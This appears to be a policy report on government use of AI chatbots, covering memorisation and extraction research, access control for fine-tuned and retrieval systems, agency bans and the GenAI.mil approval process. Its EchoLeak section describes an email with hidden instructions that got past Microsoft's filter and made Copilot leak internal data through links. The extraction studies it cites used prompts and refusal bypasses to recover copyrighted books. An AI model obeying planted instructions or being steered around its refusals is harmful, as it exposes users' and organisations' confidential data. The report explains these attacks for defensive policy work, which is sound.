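A model is therefore unlikely to memorise a sentence that one official types once. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the larger Hubble collection, so a single copy would make up a far smaller share of its training data. But some risk remains. Wei and colleagues found that even one copy of a test question could improve a model's score on some tests.

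Providers may also use customers' chats late in training, when they teach the model to answer well. The effect of timing suggests that such text would be easier to extract. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering many examples from this stage of training. Some outputs differed from the originals only in trivial details, and the researchers estimate that ordinary text matching would have missed at least 90% of what they found. Their method needs control over the model's input format, which users of closed models normally don't have.

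The risk also depends on how the provider uses the chats. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that code-completion models were much less likely to memorise examples through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers, than through direct fine-tuning on the same examples.

The repetition can come from many people and in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of a biography and could then retrieve the person's private details. By the same reasoning, aggregation matters for training as well as for stored logs, because a model is more likely to memorise an unannounced operation that hundreds of officials discuss with a chatbot than one mentioned in a single prompt.

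Developers can also train a model in a way that makes it less likely to copy its training text. The makers of Apertus, an open model, left selected tokens out of the training calculation so that the model never learned complete sequences. According to *Apertus* (2025), the model's recall of planted book passages stayed at the baseline no matter how often the passages appeared in training. This method protects the exact wording, but a model could still learn a fact and express it differently.

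### What researchers have recovered from real models

By 2020, researchers had identified only 600 memorised training examples from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 from ChatGPT with $200 of queries, as they describe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Their prompt made ChatGPT stop responding in its usual chatbot style, and they checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. The attack worked only on the version they tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

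Recent work has concentrated on books, largely because of copyright lawsuits. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a large book collection, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The researchers got it to reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from the first few words. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the model's training, and it produced only copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places.

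Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks, including training to refuse and filters on the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these safeguards in August and September 2025. They gave four models a short opening from a book, and if a model continued it correctly, they repeatedly asked for more. For two of the models, they needed an additional technique to get past refusals. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

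| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word | Cost of the repeated requests | Did the researchers have to bypass refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so the figures are not a ranking. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and a novel published after the models' training yielded nothing. All four models are now more than a year old, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers' 90-day notice to the companies ended in December 2025.

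Safeguards of this kind hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models on an ordinary writing task. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not part of the fine-tuning. Training on one novelist's work led them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 others. An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model for its own drafting work could unintentionally weaken the maker's protections.

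A model can also memorise a passage that nobody could realistically extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguished memorisation from extractability by comparing a model's behaviour on its training text with its behaviour on similar text it had never seen. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably recover only 12.3% word for word. Extracting the least likely passages would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand requests a second.

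The same researchers showed that short matches are poor evidence that a model has memorised a text. They gave OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, the openings of Wikipedia passages. It produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but it would also do so for roughly 1.8% of comparable passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the two figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. A familiar phrase in a chatbot's answer is thus weak evidence that a colleague's prompt has leaked, especially if the phrase is standard wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that licences and other boilerplate were particularly common among the texts its model completed exactly.

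Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a government secret from an official's prompt appeared in a model's answer to another user. In the experiments, researchers recovered published books, public web pages and text they had planted, much of which appeared in the training data many times. The results show that large models can store long documents and that safeguards sometimes fail to stop models from reproducing them, but not that a model will reproduce a memo pasted into a prompt once.

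The lack of a documented case is only partly reassuring, because such a leak would be hard to recognise. Researchers confirm an extraction by comparing it with the original text, which an outsider would not have for a secret memo. Models also invent convincing text. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and plot but no passage long enough to count as copied. A foreign intelligence officer who obtained a plausible fuel memo would have similar reason to doubt that it was real. Short details are more dangerous because an attacker can check them, for example by trying a password or calling a telephone number.

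### A model fine-tuned on restricted files

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of documents, often to teach it an organisation's vocabulary and formats. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own restricted files has already taken the first two steps towards a leak by keeping the files and choosing them for training. The third step, memorisation, also becomes more likely because fine-tuning commonly passes over a small set of documents several times. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested this with invented documents mixed into ordinary web text. The models quickly memorised these documents word for word, but could complete almost none of the similar documents that the researchers had held back from training.

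An agency should assume that a fine-tuned model can reproduce any file in its training set. The model takes on the highest marking among those files. If the set contains 10,000 documents marked CUI and one marked Secret, the agency must treat the model as Secret and run it on a system approved for that level.

Besides clearance, officials need a work-related reason to see a classified file, a rule known as need-to-know. An ordinary file store enforces this rule by checking each request for a document. A model trained on classified files does not store each one in a separate set of parameters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without degrading the model.

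Instructing a model to withhold a project from certain staff is not dependable. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models may appear to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed policies. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that lets people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to see all its training data. This rule is safe, but it can leave very few people permitted to use a model trained on many projects.

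One workaround is to train a separate adapter, a small set of additional parameters, for each access level. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a system that selects and combines adapters when a user asks a question. An agency with ten restricted projects would need ten adapters, whereas training a complete model for every combination of permissions could require 1,023 models. But permissions may also vary within a project, and *Permit* (2026) notes that the overhead of such methods grows with the number of roles, permission levels and subject areas.

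Mistakes are also difficult to correct after training. Deleting a wrongly included file does not change the trained model. The agency can retrain from a clean set or try to make the model "unlearn" the file, but *Position* (2026) notes that unlearning often degrades the model as a whole.

### Retrieval and the permissions behind it

Retrieval avoids most of this by keeping the documents outside the model. When the supply officer asks about fuel stocks, the software searches the agency's files, excludes those the officer may not open, and copies the relevant passages into the prompt. If the agency withdraws the officer's access to a folder, the next search should exclude it. The passages still go to whichever computer runs the model, so the provider's retention terms apply to them as they do to anything an officer types.

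For restricted files, retrieval is usually the better choice because the agency can give different users different access. But the software must check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer. Suppose five officials share a chat and one asks the assistant a question. If the software checks only that person's permissions, it may show the other four a file they are not allowed to open. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* argues for checking all intended recipients at every stage.

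Even a correct check only applies the permissions that people have set, and these are often too broad. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can draw on emails, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Suppose a manager shared a list of disciplinary cases with a whole department by mistake. The list may have done no harm for years because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches everything the user can open could bring it up in reply to a question about staffing, without breaking any access rule. An agency therefore has to look for overshared files before it turns the assistant on.

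### EchoLeak: instructions hidden in an email

Retrieval creates a second weakness because the model receives the retrieved documents and the user's question together as text, and it cannot reliably tell the documents' contents from instructions it should follow. An outsider can exploit this by writing instructions into a document that the assistant will later retrieve, a method known as prompt injection.

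In 2025 the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak internal files, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like a message to a human reader to get past Microsoft's filter. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions, and put information from those files into a link or image address that led to the attacker's server.

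Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so tighter file permissions would have reduced the damage but not prevented the attack. The attack worked because a stranger's email could influence what Copilot did with internal documents. On a network with no outside connection, the information could not have reached the attacker's server, although planted instructions could still have distorted Copilot's answers.

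Microsoft rates the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 in its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which is reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5. The lower score rules out damage beyond the vulnerable product and any alteration of data by the attacker, while Microsoft's score allows for both.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*, and published the entry on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers did not need to do anything. In August 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed another flaw of the same general type, with a severity of 6.5, through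 which Copilot's business chat could disclose information (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025)).

### Copilot and the confidential emails

The next widely reported Copilot failure did not involve an attacker. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a data-loss prevention policy meant to stop Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

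Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft began to release a fix in early February, and it had reached most affected environments by 20 February, according to TechInformed. The published notices do not include the number of organisations or emails involved, or the date the error entered the software. Microsoft issued a service advisory for the fault, a type of notice that does not carry a severity score like the one it gave EchoLeak.

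According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft said that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible because sent emails and drafts normally belong to the person who asks for the summary. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, refers to "privacy breaches", but there is no public evidence that an outsider or an unauthorised colleague read anything.

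The fault still mattered, because these organisations had decided that Copilot should not process the emails for anyone. A ministry might do this to keep a draft negotiating position away from an outside service, or to stop extracts from spreading without their label. The warning went to public bodies as well as companies. The support portal of Britain's National Health Service reposted Microsoft's notice, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, but this does not show that Copilot summarised any health service emails.

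Any customer could have found the error by putting a harmless email with a confidential label in each folder and asking Copilot to summarise it. A test that used only the inbox would have missed the error.

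## Whether to block public chatbots on official computers

An agency can test Copilot with a harmless labelled email because it administers the product. For a public chatbot that employees open with private accounts, it can only decide whether to allow the chatbot on office computers and what staff may type into it. Agencies have four main policies to choose from. One relies on a gateway, a service that gives staff access to one or more models through the agency's log-in and under its contract.

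| Policy | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every public chatbot | Staff pasting official text into a known chatbot from an office computer | Staff lose the tool for harmless work too | Staff turn to private phones, or to AI features inside software the filter allows |
| Block named services | Text reaching the suppliers the agency trusts least | Little, if similar services stay open | A new service stays open until someone adds it to the list |
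| Allow public or low-sensitivity text only | Uploads of restricted material, if staff judge it correctly | Training and monitoring software | Someone misjudges a document, or rewords it so that the software misses it |
| Send staff to an approved gateway | Text going to a provider without a contract, and use that nobody logs | Licences, a security review and people to run it | Too few licences or weak models drive staff back to the public versions |

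Agencies often mix these policies. The Swedish Government Offices, for example, block some services by name and send staff to approved ones instead.

### Blocking every public chatbot

On 29 September 2023 the US Space Force sent its members a memo banning them from using web-based generative AI on government computers. According to Tech.co's *US Space Force Bans AI Tools Like ChatGPT Over Security Fears*, the service was worried about "data aggregation risks". A complete block addresses that worry better than a rule based on markings, because the markings on single documents don't account for what those documents could reveal when combined.

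The Space Force called the measure a "strategic pause" and meant it to be temporary. Its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, expected AI to "revolutionize our workforce", and the service formed a task force with other Pentagon offices to work out how its members could use AI responsibly. They can now use approved chatbots through GenAI.mil.

India's finance ministry was also concerned about confidentiality. On 29 January 2025 its Department of Expenditure wrote to all the ministry's departments that AI tools and apps on office devices "may be strictly avoided", naming ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples (Rediff, *Finance ministry bans ChatGPT, DeepSeek on office devices over data risk*, 2025). The quoted wording is an instruction to officers and doesn't mention a network filter, though Rediff called it a ban. Without a filter, the rule works only if officers obey it. The ministry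 does not appear to have published a revision.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to about 20 million people, banned public chatbots through its general policy on computer use. *Britain's Social Security has banned its staff from using ChatGPT* (Hogg, 2024) quotes the policy: "Users must not attempt to access public AI applications". The ban applied to all DWP business and all DWP-approved devices, so staff could not use ChatGPT for official work even on a private phone. They could still use approved private applications within the department's systems, and the DWP was testing a tool based on Microsoft Copilot.

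Hogg found no official reason for the ban. Trendall (2025), in *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*, attributed it to caution about the amount and sensitivity of the personal data the department holds.

A blanket ban has become harder to enforce since then. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* points out that search engines and office software now include generative AI, often without notifying the user. A filter that blocks ChatGPT's address does not block an assistant built into a permitted search engine. Exceptions also weaken a ban. CISA's acting head, for example, received one and uploaded contracting files.

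### Blocking services by name

In May 2025 the DWP reversed its policy. Trendall quotes the new wording: "Where accessible, users can use AI tools on DWP devices for official business". Staff need a business reason, and a governance board must approve any use that involves personal or sensitive data or the department's unpublished code. Because the policy says "where accessible", the department can keep blocking particular sites without rewriting it.

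The DWP still barred DeepSeek, and Trendall believed it was the first UK department to do so explicitly. When MPs asked whether others would follow, ministers repeatedly replied that the government used only "corporately assured" generative AI tools to process its information. The DWP policy is consistent with that answer only if staff keep government information out of unassured online tools.

Blocking one chatbot barely inconveniences staff who can use several others. It addresses concerns about a particular supplier, such as which government can compel it to hand over data, and some governments have gone further and barred DeepSeek by law. It does not prevent careless disclosure, because a benefit claimant's record leaves the Department for Work and Pensions' systems whether an employee pastes it into DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Staff may also reach the blocked company's model through a wrapper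 app with a different name.

### Allowing public tools for low-sensitivity text

Australia's federal guidance recommends that agencies let staff use public chatbots by default for information up to OFFICIAL, and give priority to security-assessed business products that can handle information above that level. OFFICIAL includes routine papers that the government has not published, so the guidance is more generous than a rule that allows only public information. An agency can still vary access by an employee's role and security clearance.

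The Australian Government suggests supporting the rule with upload blockers, splash screens and data-loss prevention. An upload blocker would stop someone from attaching a 12,000-row spreadsheet, but not from retyping a paragraph into the chatbot. A splash screen reminds users of the rule before the chatbot opens, which mainly helps people who have forgotten it. None of these controls deals with aggregation, where pieces of information that are harmless separately become sensitive when combined.

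Taiwan's defence ministry set a much stricter limit in early 2025. Taiwan News described the order as a ban on generative AI platforms, but its detailed rules on foreign services are narrower. According to the Taipei Times, military personnel may not upload military information, personal data or restricted material to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek or similar services, or use them to produce official documents. Personnel must also verify whatever they find on these platforms, which implies that some use is allowed.

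The ministry's reasons were that the platforms collect and analyse large amounts of user data, which could expose military secrets, and that their answers may be wrong or vague. Personnel who leak secrets or damage the military's reputation face legal action.

The Taipei Times reports that the order also bans two Taiwanese systems, the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) and ANILA, which the Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology developed for military use. The concern about wrong answers could explain this part of the order, but distrust of foreign companies cannot. By banning ANILA, the ministry also ruled out the obvious choice for an approved alternative. Neither newspaper mentions a plan to replace ANILA or an end date for the order.

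### Sweden's block of October 2026

Sweden encouraged AI use before it restricted public chatbots. In January 2025, its digital government agency and its privacy authority, IMY, published guidelines to encourage public bodies to use generative AI safely (IMY, *National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched*, 2025). That August, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, and that his colleagues used AI daily. Critics worried that sensitive state information could end up in training data. His press secretary replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots (Min, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, 2025).

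On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers, as Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) reported. The Government Offices have about 5,100 staff across the prime minister's office, the foreign ministry and ten other ministries. Ekot, a news programme on the public broadcaster Sveriges Radio, had revealed the plan three days earlier, based on internal information. Digitalisation director Mikael Wettercrantz warned staff on the intranet that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security" (Dagens PS, *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster*, 2026).

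Sweden's Government Offices kept Microsoft Copilot, which they had approved after a risk assessment and with added safeguards. Employees who try to open a blocked chatbot are redirected to it, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The redirection is sensible because it offers the alternative when someone wants a chatbot. Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Euronews, adds that Copilot is covered by a special agreement between Microsoft and the Swedish government.

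Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Sverige strammer inn på KI* that the stated aim was to bring AI use into tools the employer has approved. The decision does not bind every Swedish agency, but the tax agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care, also block the two chatbots. The Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, was still considering whether to block them in late October.

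#### Whose audit?

Reports disagree about whether an audit prompted the decision. According to Закон і Бізнес, Wettercrantz attributed the decision to a review earlier in 2026 of AI tools used by staff of the Swedish Transport Administration, a separate agency. Anadolu Ajansı's *İsveç'te hükümet çalışanları yapay zeka araçları ChatGPT ve Claude'u kullanmayacak* (2026) also mentions an inquiry in early 2026 but doesn't name the agency.

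Reports that cite Swedish broadcasters directly give a different account. Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*, which links to Sveriges Radio, describes two separate reviews. The Government Offices carried out their own check and then tightened Copilot's security, while the Transport Administration's internal audit found that staff had entered sensitive information into ten AI tools. InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), which cites both Sveriges Radio and the public television broadcaster SVT, mentions only the first review. Dagens PS's summary of the Ekot report mentions neither and gives the lack of agreements as the reason for the block.

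Most likely, the Transport Administration's audit illustrated the risk, and some outlets reported it as the reason for the block. The word "problematic" in the headline of Collins (2026), *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*, seems to come from that audit. The audit is evidence of misuse at a transport agency, but it does not show that anyone in a ministry pasted sensitive text into ChatGPT.

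#### Access through Intric

Some ministry staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through Intric, a commercial gateway made by a Stockholm company of the same name. Intric (2026) announced on 8 July, more than three months before the block, that it had won the Government Offices' contract. The contract lasts one year and can be extended for another, according to IT-Branschen's *Intric Wins Procurement with the Government Offices for Suverän AI Platform*. Dagens PS, following Ekot, says the Government Offices developed the platform themselves, but Ekot may be referring to the assistants that officials have built on it.

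ZenML's *Scaling AI Assistants Across Swedish Government Offices Through Rapid Experimentation* (2025) summarises two officials' account of the project. Their unit had been experimenting since spring 2023 and chose the Intric platform because it could switch between Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and open-weight models hosted in Sweden. Employees upload documents and write standing instructions, which the assistant uses to answer questions. One department that oversees 40 state-owned companies reportedly cut an analysis from 24 weeks to 6. The figure comes from the project's own staff, but it suggests what a ministry could lose by blocking AI without providing an alternative.

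Licences were scarce during the pilots, so heads of unit nominated employees and the innovation team chose among them. When the team suggested switching from GPT-4 to Claude Opus, many users did, and the organisation then learned from the invoice that Opus cost ten times as much per token. Officials also weren't sure whether logs of conversations with an assistant counted as public documents under Swedish transparency law. An agency that moves its staff to a gateway gains a record of their use, but it may have to disclose it.

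The gateway clearly changes the contract and the log-in, but it is less clear whether it changes where the text goes. Intric advertises Swedish infrastructure "without dependence on foreign cloud services", and a locally hosted open-weight model would fit that description. But Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are not available for download, so a prompt to either must still reach computers run by its maker or by a cloud company the maker works with. Intric's announcement does not explain how the Government Offices handle those requests.

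Copilot also carries risks, as the EchoLeak flaw and the error with confidential emails showed. For security reasons, the Government Offices have not published the details of their tighter settings, so outsiders can't judge whether those settings would have prevented either failure. By approving Copilot, the Government Offices replaced the risk of unknown contracts with the more manageable risk of faults in a product they administer.

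### Do bans push staff to private phones?

The main objection to blocking is that employees can ask the same question on a private phone, where the agency cannot see it. A ban could therefore reduce the number of leaks while making the remaining ones much harder to find. Fear of punishment might also discourage staff from reporting a mistake.

The Australian Government takes this view, stating that restrictive policies "drive significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight", but it gives no figures. The Thomson Reuters survey shows that hidden use exists, but not that bans cause it. Some of the people who admitted to hidden use may work for agencies that never blocked or approved any chatbot.

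Supporters of blocking can reply that the objection applies mainly when staff have no approved alternative. Someone who is redirected to a good approved chatbot has little reason to retype a question on a phone. Even a block without an alternative probably prevents some of the worst leaks, because moving a large spreadsheet or a long contract to a private device takes more effort than typing a short question.

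This reply depends on the quality of the approved tool and on who can use it. A slow chatbot that refuses ordinary requests won't keep people away from the public version. An excellent gateway won't either if only one employee in ten has a licence and the others have nothing adequate. Sweden's arrangement looks reasonable because staff without access to Intric can use Copilot, though they may not find it good enough.

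No agency discussed here has published measurements of hidden use before and after a block, and there seems to be no public study that compares the two. An agency's own network records cannot show how much use has moved to personal phones. Suppose 300 employees of a ministry use ChatGPT on office computers and the ministry then blocks it. The records will show no successful visits to ChatGPT whether 20 or 200 of those employees turn to their phones and the rest switch to an approved tool.

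Researchers could survey staff anonymously before and after a block, count log-ins to the approved tool, and compare the results with those from a similar agency that had not yet blocked chatbots. They would also need to ask what staff typed, since a grammar question entered on a private phone matters far less than a draft budget. Such a comparison might have been possible in Sweden in October 2026, when the tax agency had a block and the Enforcement Authority was still deciding. Without this evidence, the case for combining a block with an approved tool rests on plausible reasoning about how people behave.

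### Approved tools and the timing of restrictions

The DWP and the Space Force both began with broad restrictions and later allowed more use. The DWP was already testing a Copilot-based tool when it banned ChatGPT, and it reopened access to public tools the following year. Space Force members now have GenAI.mil. Approved tools let both agencies permit AI without relying entirely on consumer terms of service.

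The timing does not prove that approved tools caused the change. Trendall reports that the DWP wanted to speed up its use of AI while restricting some capabilities, and the department may instead have become more comfortable with the technology. Its new policy also allows some public tools, so the change was not just a move to an internal product. For the Space Force, the available reports describe a temporary pause and a later approved platform, but no formal decision linking the two.

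Sweden moved in the opposite direction, from open use to a block, but it too had approved tools in place first. Copilot was available, and the Government Offices had signed the Intric contract in July, so they could block the public chatbot websites in October without taking AI away from their staff. An agency without approved tools would face a harder choice, because a block would also stop its staff from using AI for drafting, translation and other harmless work.

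Some governments have yet to tell staff clearly whether they may use public chatbots on official computers. The Norwegian technology news site Digi began asking in late October 2026 whether Norwegian officials could use open AI services on their work computers, and on 6 November it still had no clear reply. Without an answer, employees have to guess whether opening a chatbot breaks a rule.

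## Approving a government version for unclassified work

An agency can advise staff more easily when it has an approved tool to recommend. Its officials must first decide what information the tool may handle, find computers to run it on, test it and formally accept the remaining risk. The Pentagon's experience is among the best documented. Its armed services ran their own chatbots from 2024 until GenAI.mil replaced most of them.

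### The Air Force and Army chatbots

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. Users logged in with their military identity cards and could use it to answer questions, draft correspondence, write code and retrieve passages from documents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted troops to have an approved chatbot so that they would not put sensitive data into an unapproved one. The laboratory offered it free to units and saw it as a stopgap until commercial tools passed security review. More than 80,000 people tried it in the first three months, and 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the time it closed.

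The Army built its own chatbot, CamoGPT. It also set up a paid service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on a product from the company Ask Sage and gives units a choice of commercial models. The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks in April 2025, and the Workspace went online a month later.

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms that NIPRGPT had an authority to operate, but an Air Force official's approval does not oblige the Army to accept the same risk. The Army blocked NIPRGPT, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief in the Army's cloud agency, described the block as part of a move from experiments to full use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Breaking Defense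 (2025) that other tools were affected too, and that the Army still had to keep records and answer freedom of information requests when it used AI. These explanations are about policy more than any particular flaw in NIPRGPT. The Army was also about to open a competing product, which may have made the decision easier.

The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, earlier than it had planned. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, told users to export anything important or rebuild it elsewhere, but DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that the Air Force gave them no export tool. The shutdown memo did not make clear what would happen to the data still on the system. NIPRGPT had begun as an experiment, but by then people kept official work in it, so an approval should have included a plan for getting that work out.

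Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting money building something it could buy. The argument ended in their favour with GenAI.mil, which uses commercial models. By early February 2026, every service except the Coast Guard had adopted it, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Army did not completely cut off its older models, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's description of GenAI.mil as the only approved platform seems too strong.

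### From permitted information to monitoring

The rules for approving a system are spread across many documents, but the work comes in roughly this order.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted information | The mission owner, with the offices that own the data | A list of information types and uses, and the matching Impact Level |
| Choose the hosting | The mission owner and the contracting officer | A cloud service approved at that level, and a map of where prompts, files and search queries go |
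| Assess the security controls | DISA for the cloud service; security assessors for the agency's own system | A security plan, test results, and a dated list of weaknesses still to fix |
| Fix retention and training terms | The contracting officer, lawyers and records staff | Contract terms on storage, human access, training and deletion |
| Test | The technical team and people who try to attack the system | Results from attempted attacks and from realistic tasks |
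| Sign the authority to operate | The authorising official | The complete file, with the remaining risks and any conditions |
| Release | The programme office and each service's network managers | Working log-ins, written rules, training and a place to report problems |
| Monitor | The mission owner and network defenders | Logs, incident reports, and new tests after each change of model |

Officials can easily get the first step wrong by copying the definition of an Impact Level. An IL5 approval covers personal records that are controlled unclassified information (CUI), but when GenAI.mil opened, people told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had given them little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). Some were already using it to write performance reviews. A supervisor could reasonably have thought that the approval allowed personal data but the Pentagon's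 instruction banned it.

Hosting takes longer than signing up for an account because the agency needs a separate copy of the service. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask for. While DISA builds this environment, the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

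The contract has to cover what the security assessment does not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that officials who buy AI struggle with contract terms, the protection of government data, and early testing. They often buy AI as a continuing service, so the provider may change the product after the agency has tested it. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promises that data on GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and is not used to train the company's public or commercial models, but it does not give a retention period. The platform keeps chat histories, so the department still needs a rule on how long to store them and who may read them.

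Tests of accuracy need a separate plan from tests of security. Suppose the supply officer's unit wants to use a chatbot to summarise fuel memos. A tester could take 200 old memos and compare each summary with the original. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 200 summaries is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰.

A model that gets about 1.5% of summaries wrong still has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 200 memos, so a perfect score doesn't rule out about 150 bad summaries in every 10,000. The unit has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable, and its answer should be different for a weekly newsletter and a fuel order. The result applies only to the model tested. If the provider replaces that model, the error rate may change even if the encryption and log-in system stay the same.

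### GenAI.mil opens with Gemini

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Staff across the Pentagon saw a pop-up on their computers with the platform's logo above the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official said people in his office wondered whether they had been hacked. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memo telling every member of the department to log in, learn the platform and use it in their work immediately.

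CDAO offered free training to all employees, but more than a week after GenAI.mil launched, some told DefenseScoop they had not seen any. A senior enlisted Air Force leader decided not to use the platform until somebody told him which tasks it was for. Others asked where their prompts went, who could see them and whether the companies would train on them.

Opinions of the product varied. One senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the Army had received, if not the best. A defence official said that people were "furious" because it could do less than NIPRGPT. An infantry corporal used it to write standing procedures for his company and said it suggested things he had missed, but he warned that everything needed checking. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans from it, but they lacked military terms and contained some generic filler.

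The sharpest technical complaint was about web search. CDAO presented the connection to Google Search as a way to make answers more reliable and reduce invented ones. The defence official called it "catastrophic for accuracy", because by default the chatbot drew on stored web pages that nobody in the department had chosen. Users could switch the feature off, but nobody had taught them how or why. Both views are reasonable for different questions. A web search helps with the population of a city, but the correct torque for a helicopter bolt should come only from the maintenance manual. Earlier military chatbots relied on documents that users had selected for a particular job, which made answers from the wrong source less likely.

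### The long wait for ChatGPT and Grok

The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform. In June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. According to Nextgov, work on a version for CUI began only in February, so the announcement came near the start of the approval process. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January, had set a target of making new models available within 30 days of public release. A company with an already approved environment might meet that target for its next model, but ChatGPT's first approval took nearly seven times as long.

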